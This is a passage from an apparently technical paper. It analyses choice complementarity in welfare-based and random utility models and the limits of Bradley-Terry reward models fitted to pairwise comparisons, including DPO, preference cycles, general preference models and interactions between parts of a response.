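### Submodularity and separable regularisers

A function is submodular if improving one alternative adds less when another has already improved. For example, two responses with utility 0 give a softmax $w$ of 0.69. Raising one utility to 1 adds 0.62, and then raising the other to 1 adds 0.38.

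Feng and colleagues (2018) prove that all the alternatives in a welfare-based model are substitutes if and only if $w$ is submodular. This is because a tiny improvement to $i$ increases $w$ at the rate $P_i$, so this gain shrinks as $j$ improves exactly when $P_i$ falls.

It's often easier to look at the regulariser. Suppose $V$ is separable, meaning that it is a sum $\sum_i V_i(y_i)$ with one strictly convex term per alternative. Feng and colleagues show that the alternatives are then always substitutes. If the terms are smooth and every alternative has a positive probability, the agent's optimum satisfies

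$$u_i - V_i'(y_i) = \lambda \qquad \text{for every } i$$

where $\lambda$ is a single number that does the work of $c$ in the model with the log cost. When $u_j$ rises, $\lambda$ must rise too, and every other probability falls because each $V_i'$ is increasing.

The softmax rule, the model with the log cost, and a 2009 model by Natarajan, Song and Teo all have separable regularisers. In the 2009 model, the modeller knows the noise distribution of each alternative but not how the noise terms correlate. The best correlation can change with the utilities, yet raising one alternative's utility never raises another's probability. Noise that responds to the utilities is therefore necessary for complementarity but not sufficient. The regulariser's penalty on one alternative's probability must also depend on the probabilities of the others.

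### A hidden fourth option

The simplest example adds one term to the softmax welfare function. Let A, B and C have utilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let

$$w = \log\big(e^a + e^b + e^c + e^{(a+b)/2}\big)$$

Write $W$ for the sum inside the logarithm and $m$ for its last term. Differentiating $w$ gives

$$P_A = \frac{e^a + \tfrac12 m}{W}, \qquad P_B = \frac{e^b + \tfrac12 m}{W}, \qquad P_C = \frac{e^c}{W}$$

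Differentiating $P_A$ with respect to $b$, and using $m^2 = e^{a+b}$ to simplify, gives

$$\frac{\partial P_A}{\partial b} = \frac{m\,\big(e^c - e^a - e^b - 4m\big)}{4W^2}$$

So A and B are complements when $e^c$ exceeds $e^a + e^b + 4e^{(a+b)/2}$, which means C must be considerably better than both. In the table, A's utility stays at 0 and C's at $\ln 10$ (about 2.30) while B's increases.

| Utility of B | A | B | C | A under softmax |
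|---|---|---|---|---|
| B absent | 9.1% | – | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 0 | 11.5% | 11.5% | 76.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.69 ($\ln 2$) | 11.8% | 18.8% | 69.4% | 7.7% |
| 2.30 ($\ln 10$) | 10.7% | 47.9% | 41.4% | 4.8% |
| 4.61 ($2\ln 10$) | 5.0% | 86.8% | 8.3% | 0.9% |

Introducing B raises A's share, so regularity fails. A's share peaks at 11.9% when B's utility is about 0.95, then falls as B's utility rises further and B competes more strongly with A.

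The extra term behaves like a hidden fourth option in a softmax rule. Its utility is the average of A's and B's, and the people who choose it split evenly between the two. When B's utility rises from 0 to 0.69, the share of people who choose A directly falls from 7.7% to 6.9%, as in any softmax rule. But the share who choose A through the hidden option rises from 3.8% to 4.9%, so A's total share rises.

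In the earlier example of three answers about databases, the hidden option could represent annotators who choose a product first, judging it by the average quality of the two answers that recommend it. They then pick one of those two answers at random. Improving the long answer would lead more of these annotators to choose that product, and half of them would pick the brief answer.

Feng and colleagues call the general method a crossing transformation. It starts with a welfare function for some set of options and sets each option's utility to a weighted average of the original alternatives' utilities. It then divides each option's probability among the alternatives using the same weights. The new function always meets the three conditions, and it can allow complementarity even if the original welfare function was submodular.

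### Nested logit with a parameter above one

Nested logit is a random utility model when every dissimilarity parameter $\lambda$ is between zero and one. *Convex Optimization and Online Learning* (Li, 2018) proves that it remains a welfare-based model for every positive $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above one, the model allows complementarity within a nest.

Suppose A and B share a nest that attracts a share $Q$ of all choices. The earlier expression for the sign of B's effect on A then reduces to a simple condition. Improving B helps A when

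$$Q < 1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is 2, A and B are complements whenever their nest attracts less than half of all choices.

Li works through this last case, with C alone in a second nest. The welfare function is

$$w = \log\Big(\big(e^{a/2} + e^{b/2}\big)^2 + e^c\Big)$$

Expanding the square gives $e^a + e^b + 2e^{(a+b)/2}$, so this is the earlier model with the hidden fourth option counted twice. The effect is therefore larger. With utilities of 0, 0 and $\ln 10$, raising B's utility to $\ln 2$ raises A's share from 14.3% to 15.3%.

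Li also derives the regulariser. If nest $k$ has share $Q_k$ and alternative $i$ has share $r_i$ within its nest, it can be written as

$$V = \sum_k Q_k \log Q_k + \sum_k \lambda_k Q_k \sum_{i \in k} r_i \log r_i$$

The representative agent values variety within nest $k$ at $\lambda_k$ times the rate for variety between nests. Verboven derived this regulariser in 1996 for parameters below one. Li proved that it stays convex above one, which Verboven had left open.

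Li cites four studies that found parameters above one in consumer data, including a 1987 study of local telephone service by Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva. Such an estimate is weak evidence of complementarity on its own. With $\lambda$ at 1.2, alternatives in a nest are complements only if the nest receives less than 17% of choices. Li also notes Börsch-Supan's finding that models with parameters above one can agree with a random utility model over a limited range of utilities.

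### A quadratic regulariser

Another way to allow complementarity is to write down a quadratic cost that depends on which alternatives the agent combines. Let

$$V(y) = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\, y_i y_j$$

where the matrix $M$ is symmetric and makes $V$ strictly convex. With three alternatives, Feng and colleagues show that all are substitutes if and only if $M_{AC} + M_{BB} \ge M_{AB} + M_{BC}$, and likewise with A or C in B's place. In their example the diagonal entries are 3, the entries for A with B and for B with C are 2, and the entry for A with C is 0. The left side is then 3 and the right side is 4, so the condition fails. The table shows what happens as A improves while B and C both have utility 0.

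| Utility of A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| −1.25 | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| −1 | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The regulariser penalises combining A with B but adds no extra penalty for combining A with C. As the agent gives more probability to A, it also moves probability from B to C. Once B has none left, A can gain probability only from C, so A and C become substitutes. Feng and colleagues plot this case and report that C gains probability when A's utility is between −1.5 and −1. That range is correct if the regulariser includes a factor of one half, which their formula omits.

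### What the class still rules out

Convexity means that improving an alternative never makes people less likely to choose it. This rules out some plausible behaviour in which the noise depends on the utilities. In the earlier example of inattentive annotators, improving C raised A's share. But C's own share fell from 25% to 14%, because careful readers could see that it was still the worst. No welfare-based model can produce the choices both before and after the improvement if C's utility rose and the others stayed the same.

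As in random utility models, cross-effects are symmetric if $w$ has continuous second derivatives. This symmetry is reasonable for two products of the same brand but awkward for the attraction effect. Suppose a poor summary makes people more likely to choose a thorough one, and improving the poor summary slightly would increase that likelihood further. A smooth welfare-based model then implies that improving the thorough summary slightly would make more people choose the poor one, when one would expect fewer to do so.

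An alternative also cannot make all the others more likely to be chosen, because the choice probabilities must sum to one. In the example with the hidden option, C is always a substitute for both A and B.

With two alternatives, every welfare-based choice model is a random utility model. Translation invariance makes the probability of choosing A depend only on A's utility minus B's, and convexity ensures that this probability never falls as the difference grows. If large differences also make the choice nearly certain, the probability, as a function of the difference, is the cumulative distribution function of some random variable. Taking that variable as B's noise minus A's gives a random utility model with the same choice probabilities. With three or more alternatives, the welfare-based class is strictly larger than the class of random utility models.

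### Estimating these models from choices

Feng and colleagues expected the usual estimation methods to work for models with complementarity but left the details to later research. Allen (2017), in *Essays on Identification*, had already addressed much of the problem in two chapters written with John Rehbeck. Allen and Rehbeck study perturbed utility models, in which a representative agent maximises average utility minus a regulariser and may choose quantities of several goods as well as probabilities. Each alternative's utility depends on its own observed characteristics, which don't affect the regulariser. Average choices still fit the model when people differ in unobserved ways, as long as those differences are independent of the observed characteristics.

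Allen and Rehbeck show that one can learn about utilities without knowing the regulariser. Suppose each alternative $k$ has one characteristic $x_k$, which changes its utility $v_k$. Because cross-effects are symmetric in utility, any difference between the two observed cross-effects must come from the characteristics:

$$\frac{\partial P_k / \partial x_l}{\partial P_l / \partial x_k} = \frac{\partial v_l / \partial x_l}{\partial v_k / \partial x_k}$$

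For example, suppose a dollar off one pizza lowers the share of a second by one percentage point, while an extra topping on the second lowers the share of the first by three points. The topping is then worth three dollars. Repeating such comparisons over a range of characteristics recovers the utilities, up to a choice of zero point and unit. The method works whether the cross-effects are positive or negative, as long as they aren't zero.

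Allen and Rehbeck detect complementarity by dividing the change in one alternative's share by the change in the improved alternative's share. A positive ratio means the two alternatives are complements. The characteristic that changes must affect the utility of only one alternative, so a camera review that changes buyers' opinion of the whole brand would give a misleading result.

They also fitted a model to data that Louviere and colleagues published in 2013, from an online survey in which people repeatedly chose among five pizzas. The model, called paired combinatorial logit, puts every pair of alternatives in its own nest, with its own parameter $\lambda_{jk}$:

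$$w = \log \sum_{j<k} \big(e^{u_j/\lambda_{jk}} + e^{u_k/\lambda_{jk}}\big)^{\lambda_{jk}}$$

If utilities can take any value, this model is a random utility model only when every parameter is at most one. The alternatives were positions in a row from left to right. Allen and Rehbeck estimated the parameters for adjacent positions, counting the two ends as adjacent, and set the rest to one.

| Positions | Estimate of $\lambda$ | Standard error |
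|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.47 | 0.30 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.20 | 0.37 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.85 | 0.28 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 5 and 1 | 2.05 | 0.26 |

The estimate for the first two positions is 4.9 standard errors above one, more than the 2.33 required, so the test rejected the random utility version of the model.

The test found weaker substitution than a random utility model of this form allows, but it did not show that any pizza became more popular because another improved. The parameters belong to positions on a screen, so they may reflect how people scan a row of options more than how they feel about pizza. A parameter above one also implies complementarity only at some utilities. With the position intercepts set to zero, the fitted model makes the first two pizzas substitutes when all five are equally good. It makes them complements when both are two units of utility worse than the other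 three, which is roughly the effect of costing six dollars more and having three fewer toppings. Even then, the model predicts that improving one raises the other's share at a rate of only 0.3 percentage points per unit of utility.

The estimated preferences barely changed either. An extra topping was worth 2.92 Australian dollars under the softmax rule and 2.96 under the more flexible model.

Monardo, Fosgerau and de Palma (2026), in *Demand Models for Market-Level Data with Closed-Form Inverses*, offer a cheaper way to estimate such models from market shares. They specify utilities as a function of shares instead of the reverse. Let $s_j$ be the share of product $j$, $s_0$ the share of people who buy nothing, and $S_g$ the total share of nest $g$. Each nest has a parameter $\mu_g$, and a product may belong to several nests. Rearranging their model gives

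$$\log\frac{s_j}{s_0} = u_j + \sum_{g \ni j} \mu_g \log\frac{s_j}{S_g}$$

If $u_j$ is a weighted sum of characteristics plus an error, the equation is a linear regression. Shares appear on both sides of the equation, so estimating it requires instrumental variables, which are correlated with the shares but not with the error.

In ordinary nested logit, $\mu$ equals $1 - \lambda$, so $\mu$ is negative when $\lambda$ is above one. Monardo and colleagues prove that all products are substitutes if no $\mu$ is negative and the nests are either separate or contained in one another. If nests partly overlap, complementarity can arise even when the $\mu$ parameters are positive.

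Suppose A and B share one nest, B and C share another, and both nests have a parameter of 0.45. A, B and C have shares of 10%, 30% and 10%, and the other half of people buy nothing. If C's utility rises by 0.1, C gains about 1.5 percentage points, B loses 1.1, the share buying nothing falls by 0.5, and A gains 0.03. A and C share no nest, but C draws so many people from B, A's closest competitor, that A's share rises slightly. An effect this small would be hard to detect without precise estimates of the shares, which require many people choosing from the same menu.

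## What reward models fitted to pairwise comparisons can represent

Reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons of two responses, but every example of choice complementarity so far has involved at least three alternatives. Pairwise comparisons therefore include no choices in which complementarity could appear. The Bradley-Terry model adds a separate limit when its rewards are used to predict choices from larger menus. Better data would remove only the limit that comes from the comparisons.

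### Choices between two alternatives

With only responses A and B on the menu, A loses whatever B gains, and every welfare-based model is also a random utility model. Feng and colleagues prove this theorem in their 2015 paper by constructing the noise. Let $F(d)$ be the probability of choosing A when A's utility exceeds B's by $d$, and let $\xi$ be a random number that is at most $d$ with probability $F(d)$. The noise terms are

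$$\varepsilon_A = v - \max(\xi, 0), \qquad \varepsilon_B = v - \max(-\xi, 0)$$

where $v$ is the value of the welfare function when both utilities are zero. B's noise minus A's is $\xi$, which gives the required choice probabilities, and the constant $v$ makes the expected maximum equal the original welfare function too.

The construction needs a condition that is missing from the theorem's statement. Someone who always chooses between two alternatives by tossing a coin has a valid welfare function, the average of the two utilities, but $F$ is then one half everywhere, and no finite random number has that distribution. Feng and colleagues' definition of a superlinear welfare function excludes this case by requiring that welfare never fall more than a fixed amount below the utility of any alternative.

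The theorem covers even the model in which some people choose A or B through a hidden fourth option. When only A and B are on the menu and A's utility exceeds B's by $\ln 4$, people in this model choose A 71% of the time, compared with 80% under Bradley-Terry, so the hidden option looks like extra noise.

### The same pairs with different triples

In a constructed example, A and B have utility 0 and C has utility $\ln 10$, about 2.30. In the model with the hidden option, people choose A over B half the time and choose either one over C with probability 1/11. A Bradley-Terry model with rewards equal to these utilities fits all three pairs exactly, so pairwise data cannot distinguish the two models here.

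At least four populations would produce those pairwise choices. They differ in what people choose when all three responses are available.

| Population | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax rule | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| Rankings: those who prefer A to C also prefer B to C | 4.5% | 4.5% | 90.9% |
| Rankings: nobody prefers both A and B to C | 9.1% | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| Hidden fourth option | 11.5% | 11.5% | 76.9% |

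When A, B and C are all available, the softmax rule gives A a probability of 1/12 (8.3%), while the model with the hidden option gives it 1.5/13 (11.5%). In the model with the hidden option, adding B to a menu of A and C raises A's share from 9.1% to 11.5%. No random utility model can match this increase, because the proportion of people who rank B first, A second and C third would have to be −2.4%.

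The other three populations all fit random utility models, yet C's share ranges from 82% to 91%. No random utility model with these pairwise probabilities can give C a share outside that range. In such a model, C loses a three-way choice only when A or B beats it, and each does so in 1/11 of cases, so C loses between 1/11 and 2/11 of the time. Pairwise data constrain the three-way choice only if one assumes a random utility model.

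Bradley-Terry fits these pairs exactly, because A and B are equally good. If A's utility were $\ln 4$, people would choose A over C 29% of the time and B over C 9% of the time. From these rates, Bradley-Terry would predict that people choose A over B 80% of the time, but they would actually do so 71% of the time. An analyst with enough data would notice the discrepancy but couldn't attribute it to complementarity, since a random utility model with different noise also fits those three pairs.

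A small change to the example removes even this clue. Let

$$w = \log\big(e^a + e^b + e^c + e^{(a+b+c)/3}\big)$$

This model has the same form as the earlier one, but the hidden option now averages all three utilities and divides its share equally among A, B and C. If any alternative is absent, the last term is zero, so every pair follows Bradley-Terry exactly, whatever the utilities are. But when A, B and C have utilities of 0, 0 and $\ln 10$, people choose A 9.1% of the time when B is absent and 12.1% of the time when all three are available. Annotators might behave this way if they find three responses too many to compare and sometimes pick one at random. Adding B would then help A only by making them less careful. Pairwise labels could not distinguish these annotators from people who follow the softmax rule, however many labels were collected and however good or bad the responses were.

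For similar reasons, pairwise labels cannot reveal some other things people would like to learn from them. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning methods, report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences cannot identify the mix of preferences in a varied group of annotators. Identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. For example, pairwise preferences cannot distinguish the two populations of rankings in the table, even though A and B appeal to the same minority in one and to different minorities in the other.

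*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies annotators who may have no strict preference but must still pick a response. If half of the labels favour A, annotators may have firm but opposite preferences, or they may all be guessing. The paper proves that such cases cannot be distinguished from anonymous binary labels, even with a better estimator. Asking the same annotator again, or allowing annotators to abstain, makes it possible to distinguish more cases. Identifying complementarity requires observing choices from a larger menu.

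Real training data contain much less information than exact pairwise probabilities. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that developers typically compare each response only once, so $N$ responses come with about $N/2$ comparisons. By contrast, in the chatbot arena they discuss, 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 each on average. Because its data are sparse, reward modeling relies on the assumption that responses with similar features have similar rewards. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is smooth enough, a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss approaches it, up to an added constant, as comparisons accumulate. In the constructed example, such a network would at best recover the rewards 0, 0 and 2.30, which fit all four populations.

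### Using the rewards for larger menus

To predict choices from three responses, a developer must combine their rewards with a choice rule. The usual rule is softmax. For complete rankings it becomes the Plackett-Luce model, which Raheja and Pochhi describe as the generalisation of Bradley-Terry. The probability that someone ranks A first, B second and C third is

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

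The person picks a favourite by softmax, then picks the better of the remaining two by softmax. Each step treats the responses as substitutes.

Training on larger menus does not help if the model keeps this rule. Suppose people follow the model with the original hidden option, and a developer collects half of the choices from the triple, a quarter from the pair of A and C, and a quarter from the pair of B and C. A softmax model puts C's reward 2.30 above A's when fitted to the pairs alone, 1.90 above when fitted to the triple alone, and about 2.04 above when fitted to all the choices.

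| Probability of choosing A | Menu of A and C | Menu of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Actual choices | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Fitted softmax model | 11.5% | 10.3% |

The data now show complementarity, but the fitted model predicts that adding B lowers A's share. More data of the same kind would make the estimated gap more precise, but the model would still get the direction of the effect wrong.

Always picking the response with the highest reward also excludes complementarity, because adding a response to the menu can't make a different existing response win. Sun and colleagues argue that later optimisation needs only the order of the rewards, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities need not be accurate. As an alternative, they train an ordinary classifier to predict from each response separately whether it won its comparison. The classifier drops Bradley-Terry's subtraction of one reward from another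 but still gives each response a single score, so it provides no more information about larger menus.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it has the same limits. As Raheja and Pochhi explain, the language model supplies an implicit reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

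Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. DPO puts the difference between two such rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss, so it uses the same data and the same formula for comparing responses as before.

A model can give each response a single number and still represent complementarity, as welfare-based models do when they start from one fixed utility per alternative. If a developer puts the fitted rewards of 0, 0 and 2.30 into the model with the original hidden option, it correctly predicts 11.5% for A in the triple. But the developer would need to know that A and B share a hidden option and that C does not, and the pairwise labels do not contain that information.

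### Cyclic preferences

Critics of scalar rewards often have a different problem in mind, which is that majority preferences can form a cycle. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives Condorcet's classic example. A third of people rank three responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to give A a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A, which is impossible.

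This population is a distribution over rankings, so it fits a random utility model and its responses are substitutes. When all three are available, each is chosen a third of the time. A's share falls from two thirds to one third when C joins A and B, and stays at one third when B joins A and C. Bradley-Terry can therefore fail to fit cyclic preferences that involve no complementarity, while the model with the hidden option has complementarity in a case where Bradley-Terry fits every pair.

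Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that one response beats another is the difference between their rewards, so the log-odds must sum to zero around any loop of responses. In Condorcet's example each log-odds is $\ln 2$, so the sum is about 2.08. A scalar reward can fail to fit preferences even without a cycle. If people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 70% of the time each, the majorities are consistent, but Bradley-Terry would need A to beat C 84% of the time to match the first two preferences. Some distribution over rankings also fits all three 70% probabilities.

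Bradley-Terry can also give the highest reward to one response when a majority prefers another to every alternative. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their average win rate and puts B first. Xiao and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the developer replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's preference before fitting. They also observe that developers often collect only one label per pair, in which case a response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest reward. But when the majority is only 51%, a single label goes against it almost half the time, so that response may not be the one most people prefer.

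### Representation and the cost of cycles

The features a reward model uses determine which cycles it can detect. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider annotators who each follow a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities. The average of their pairwise probabilities, $\bar p$, need not fit any single reward. The reward model turns each response into a list of features $\phi$ and then turns those features into a score, so two responses with identical features must get the same reward. Let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs of responses that the features cannot distinguish. The loss above the lowest level that exact knowledge of $\bar p$ would allow is then

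$$L(r) - L^* = \mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse predictions become when the second probability replaces the first. $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two rewards. The first term, the embedding loss, is the loss from merging responses that people distinguish. The second, the agreement cost, arises when no scalar reward fits the probabilities that remain after merging.

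Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the two-thirds cycle. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the best reward gives every response the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. The agreement cost is then 0.057 per comparison of different responses. If the features merge A and C, people's preferences between B and the merged pair average 50%. The agreement cost is then zero and the embedding loss is 0.057, so the total loss is the same in both cases.

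Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the embedding loss falls as features become finer, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They tested this on synthetic preferences and on three real datasets, Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot conversations). They represented the items with pretrained sentence encoders and fitted one score to each group of items that the features could not distinguish. In all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added features. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, and they conclude that the richest representation can be worse than a coarser one.

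That conclusion doesn't follow from the decomposition. If a finer representation keeps all the old features and adds new ones, a score can still be computed from the old ones alone, so every earlier reward remains possible and the lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons cannot rise. An intermediate minimum must have another cause, such as an imperfectly fitted reward. In the DPO experiments, Dong and colleagues held the language model fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group, so they did not look for the best reward at each level of detail. A coarser representation might still predict new comparisons better, but they measured the loss on the data they used for fitting.

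The loss in agreement is also not evidence of complementarity. If everyone in the Sushi data ranked the same types, the pooled comparisons come from a distribution over rankings, so they fit a random utility model by construction. Any loss in agreement then comes from fitting one scalar reward to people with different preferences.

### General preference models

A preference model that reads both responses together can fit cycles. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, write the probability that people prefer $y$ to $x$ as $\sigma(U(x,y))$, where $U$ can be any function of the two responses. Bradley-Terry is the special case $U(x,y) = r(y) - r(x)$. Setting $U(x,y)$ to $\ln 2$ when most people prefer $y$ and to $-\ln 2$ when most prefer $x$ fits the two-thirds cycle exactly.

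Without a single reward to maximise, a developer needs another way to choose what the language model should produce. Nash learning from human feedback treats the choice as a game between two policies, which are probability distributions over responses. People compare a response from each policy, and the solution is a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. In the two-thirds cycle, that policy produces each response a third of the time. The version that Koriyama and Liang study also penalises policies for moving away from a reference model.

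Koriyama and Liang propose an alternative that moves repeatedly between responses, going from $x$ to $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{U(x,y)}$ times the reference model's probability of $y$. Over many steps, the frequency of each response converges, and these frequencies form the new policy. They prove that, when $U$ comes from a scalar reward $r$, both their method and the Nash method give the same policy as ordinary RLHF, in which each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r}$.

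In the example with rewards of 0, 0 and 2.30, and equal reference probabilities, all three methods produce A, B and C with probabilities 1/12, 1/12 and 10/12. They do so for all four populations in the table, including the one in which people choose A from the triple 11.5% of the time, because they use only $U$, which is the same for every population. The resulting policy's probabilities of producing each response also need not match how often people would choose each one if they saw all three.

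Koriyama and Liang measure how far $U$ is from a sum of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$. This distance is zero for the pairs in the complementarity example. For the two-thirds cycle, which involves no complementarity, it is $\ln 2$, as large as $U$ itself. A general preference model can represent any pattern of pairwise choices, but it can't take a third response as input.

### Pairs that no random utility model fits

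Every single pair fits some random utility model, but several pairs together may not. One ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Under any distribution over rankings, therefore,

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2$$

The two-thirds cycle reaches this limit exactly, and a stronger cycle exceeds it. Suppose annotators compare three responses in pairs and prefer whichever response in each pair does better on two of three criteria: accuracy, clarity and brevity.

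| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

Suppose the rule for annotators is to choose the response that is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity. Response A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. If annotators apply the rule correctly 75% of the time, the probabilities that they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A sum to 2.25. No random utility model fits these probabilities, because under any such model the sum is at most 2.

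These comparisons imply that regularity fails for at least one response when annotators must pick one of the three. Each response wins only 25% of the time against one of its rivals, but at least one response must get a third or more of the three-way choices. For that response, adding the third alternative to the pair in which it won 25% of the time raises its share to at least a third. The comparisons themselves do not show choice complementarity, because nobody has improved a response or added one to a menu.

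A developer cannot tell from the comparisons which response benefits. Annotators might also switch to a different rule when they see three responses, and then the rise would not show that improving one response helps another. The rise would count as choice complementarity in a model that keeps utilities fixed across menus and treats an infinitely bad response as absent. With only one label per pair, a developer could not estimate the three probabilities well enough even to detect the violation.

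For three responses, pairwise probabilities are incompatible with regularity only when they violate this inequality or the same one for the reverse cycle. If they satisfy both, some distribution over rankings reproduces all three pairwise probabilities, and its choice probabilities for the triple satisfy regularity. Bradley-Terry probabilities always satisfy both inequalities because Bradley-Terry is a random utility model. A reward model fitted with Bradley-Terry would therefore satisfy them even if the labels did not.

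### What reward models inherit

A reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons predicts choices between two responses, and for those choices Bradley-Terry excludes no complementarity that another welfare-based model could have expressed. The restriction comes from the rule a developer then uses to choose among three or more responses, not from the fitting. Applying softmax to the rewards or picking the highest makes the responses substitutes, regardless of how annotators would have chosen. A different rule could use the same rewards and allow responses to be complements, but its extra parameters would have to come from data on choices among at least three responses or from an assumption about how people make such choices.

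## Complementary parts within one response or bundle

The theorem about random utility models applies to whole alternatives, so two parts of the same response, such as a function and its tests, can still be complements.

### Items and alternatives

Suppose people can take nothing, A, B or both. Taking nothing has utility 0, A alone has utility $a$, B alone has utility $b$, and both together have utility $a + b + G$. The interaction $G$ is the amount by which the bundle is worth more than its items separately. If people choose among the four alternatives by the softmax rule, the odds of taking A, alone or in the bundle, are

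$$\frac{P(\text{take } A)}{P(\text{don't take } A)} = \frac{e^a + e^{a+b+G}}{1 + e^b} = \frac{e^a\,(1 + e^{b+G})}{1 + e^b}$$

The log of these odds changes with $b$ at the rate $\sigma(b+G) - \sigma(b)$. Since the logistic function $\sigma$ is increasing, this rate is positive exactly when $G$ is positive. The table shows a case with $a = 0$ and $G = \ln 4$, where $b$ rises from 0 to $\ln 2$.

| Alternative | Share when $b = 0$ | Share when $b = \ln 2$ |
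|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| A alone | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| B alone | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| A and B | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| *A in total* | *71.4%* | *75.0%* |

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because $b$ is part of the utility of two alternatives, and raising it improves both. If only "B alone" had improved, every other alternative would have lost share and A's total would have fallen to 62.5%. If only the bundle had improved, the other three would have lost share, but A's total would have risen to 81.8%. When both improve, A gains more through the bundle than it loses to "B alone".

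Regularity also holds for the alternatives but fails for the items. When the only options are A and nothing, half of people take A. When B and the bundle are added, 71.4% take A, either alone or in the bundle, although the share who take it alone falls from 50% to 14.3%.

The result doesn't depend on the softmax rule. Gentzkow proves it for two goods when people's tastes for them follow a joint normal distribution and may be correlated. When B improves slightly, some people switch from nothing to B and others add B to A, and neither change affects how many people take A. If $G$ is positive, some people also find the pair almost worth taking but neither item worth taking alone. They switch from nothing to both, so more people take A. If $G$ is negative, some people would like either item but don't want both, and a few of them switch from A to B, so fewer people take A.

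With three or more items, the sign of the interaction between two of them no longer determines whether they are complements or substitutes. Manzini and colleagues repeat an example from the economist Paul Samuelson, in which milk goes well with coffee but even better with tea. If coffee gets worse, people switch to tea and use more milk, so milk and coffee look like substitutes.

### Measuring the interaction with pairwise comparisons

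In reward learning, the four alternatives could be four responses to a request for a function that parses dates. All of them contain the same short explanation. One adds nothing else, one adds the function (A), one adds tests for it (B), and one adds both. The interaction is then

$$G = r(AB) - r(A) - r(B) + r(\text{nothing})$$

Any constant added to all four rewards cancels, so pairwise comparisons can identify $G$. Grouping the terms differently shows which comparisons to collect:

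$$G = \big[r(AB) - r(A)\big] - \big[r(B) - r(\text{nothing})\big]$$

The first bracket is what the tests add when the function is present, and the second is what they add when it is absent. Suppose annotators prefer the function with tests to the function alone 90% of the time, and prefer the tests alone to the plain explanation 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward differences are the log-odds, so $G = \ln 9 - \ln 1.5 = \ln 6$, or about 1.79. With 100 labels for each comparison, the standard error would be about 0.39, small enough that a modest experiment could detect this interaction.

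These two comparisons establish the sign of $G$ without the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the probability of preferring one response is an increasing function of the reward difference, called the link function, and the same function applies to both comparisons. Then 90% must correspond to a larger difference than 60%. In this example, the size of the interaction depends only slightly on the link function. It is 1.03 standard deviations of the noise in a comparison if the noise is normal, and 0.99 if it is logistic.

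The link matters more if annotators compare each response only with the plain explanation. Suppose the function alone and the tests alone each win 90% of the time, and the two together win 99%. Under the logistic link, $G$ is $\ln 99 - 2\ln 9$, or about 0.20, which makes the parts complements. Under a normal link it is about −0.24, which makes them substitutes. Calculating $G$ now means adding two reward differences and comparing the sum with a third, so the result depends on how the link converts probabilities near 100% into reward differences.

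Interpreting even the direct comparisons requires assuming that both are equally noisy. Annotators might judge two working programs carefully but choose almost at random between two responses that don't answer the request. If tests were worth the same in both cases, noise 5.4 times as large in the second comparison could account for the 90% and 60% rates. But if the tests alone lost to the plain explanation most of the time, a difference in noise could not explain the results, because the tests would have added value in one case and reduced it in the other.

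The interaction also depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose a response earns 0 with neither part, 1 with only A, 1 with only B and 2.5 with both. The interaction is then 0.5. Taking the square roots of these rewards leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged but makes the interaction −0.42. A developer who only picks the highest-scoring response would get the same one either way. But the scale matters when a language model is trained so that the probability of each response depends on the size of its reward, as in ordinary RLHF.

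### Rewards that add up separate scores

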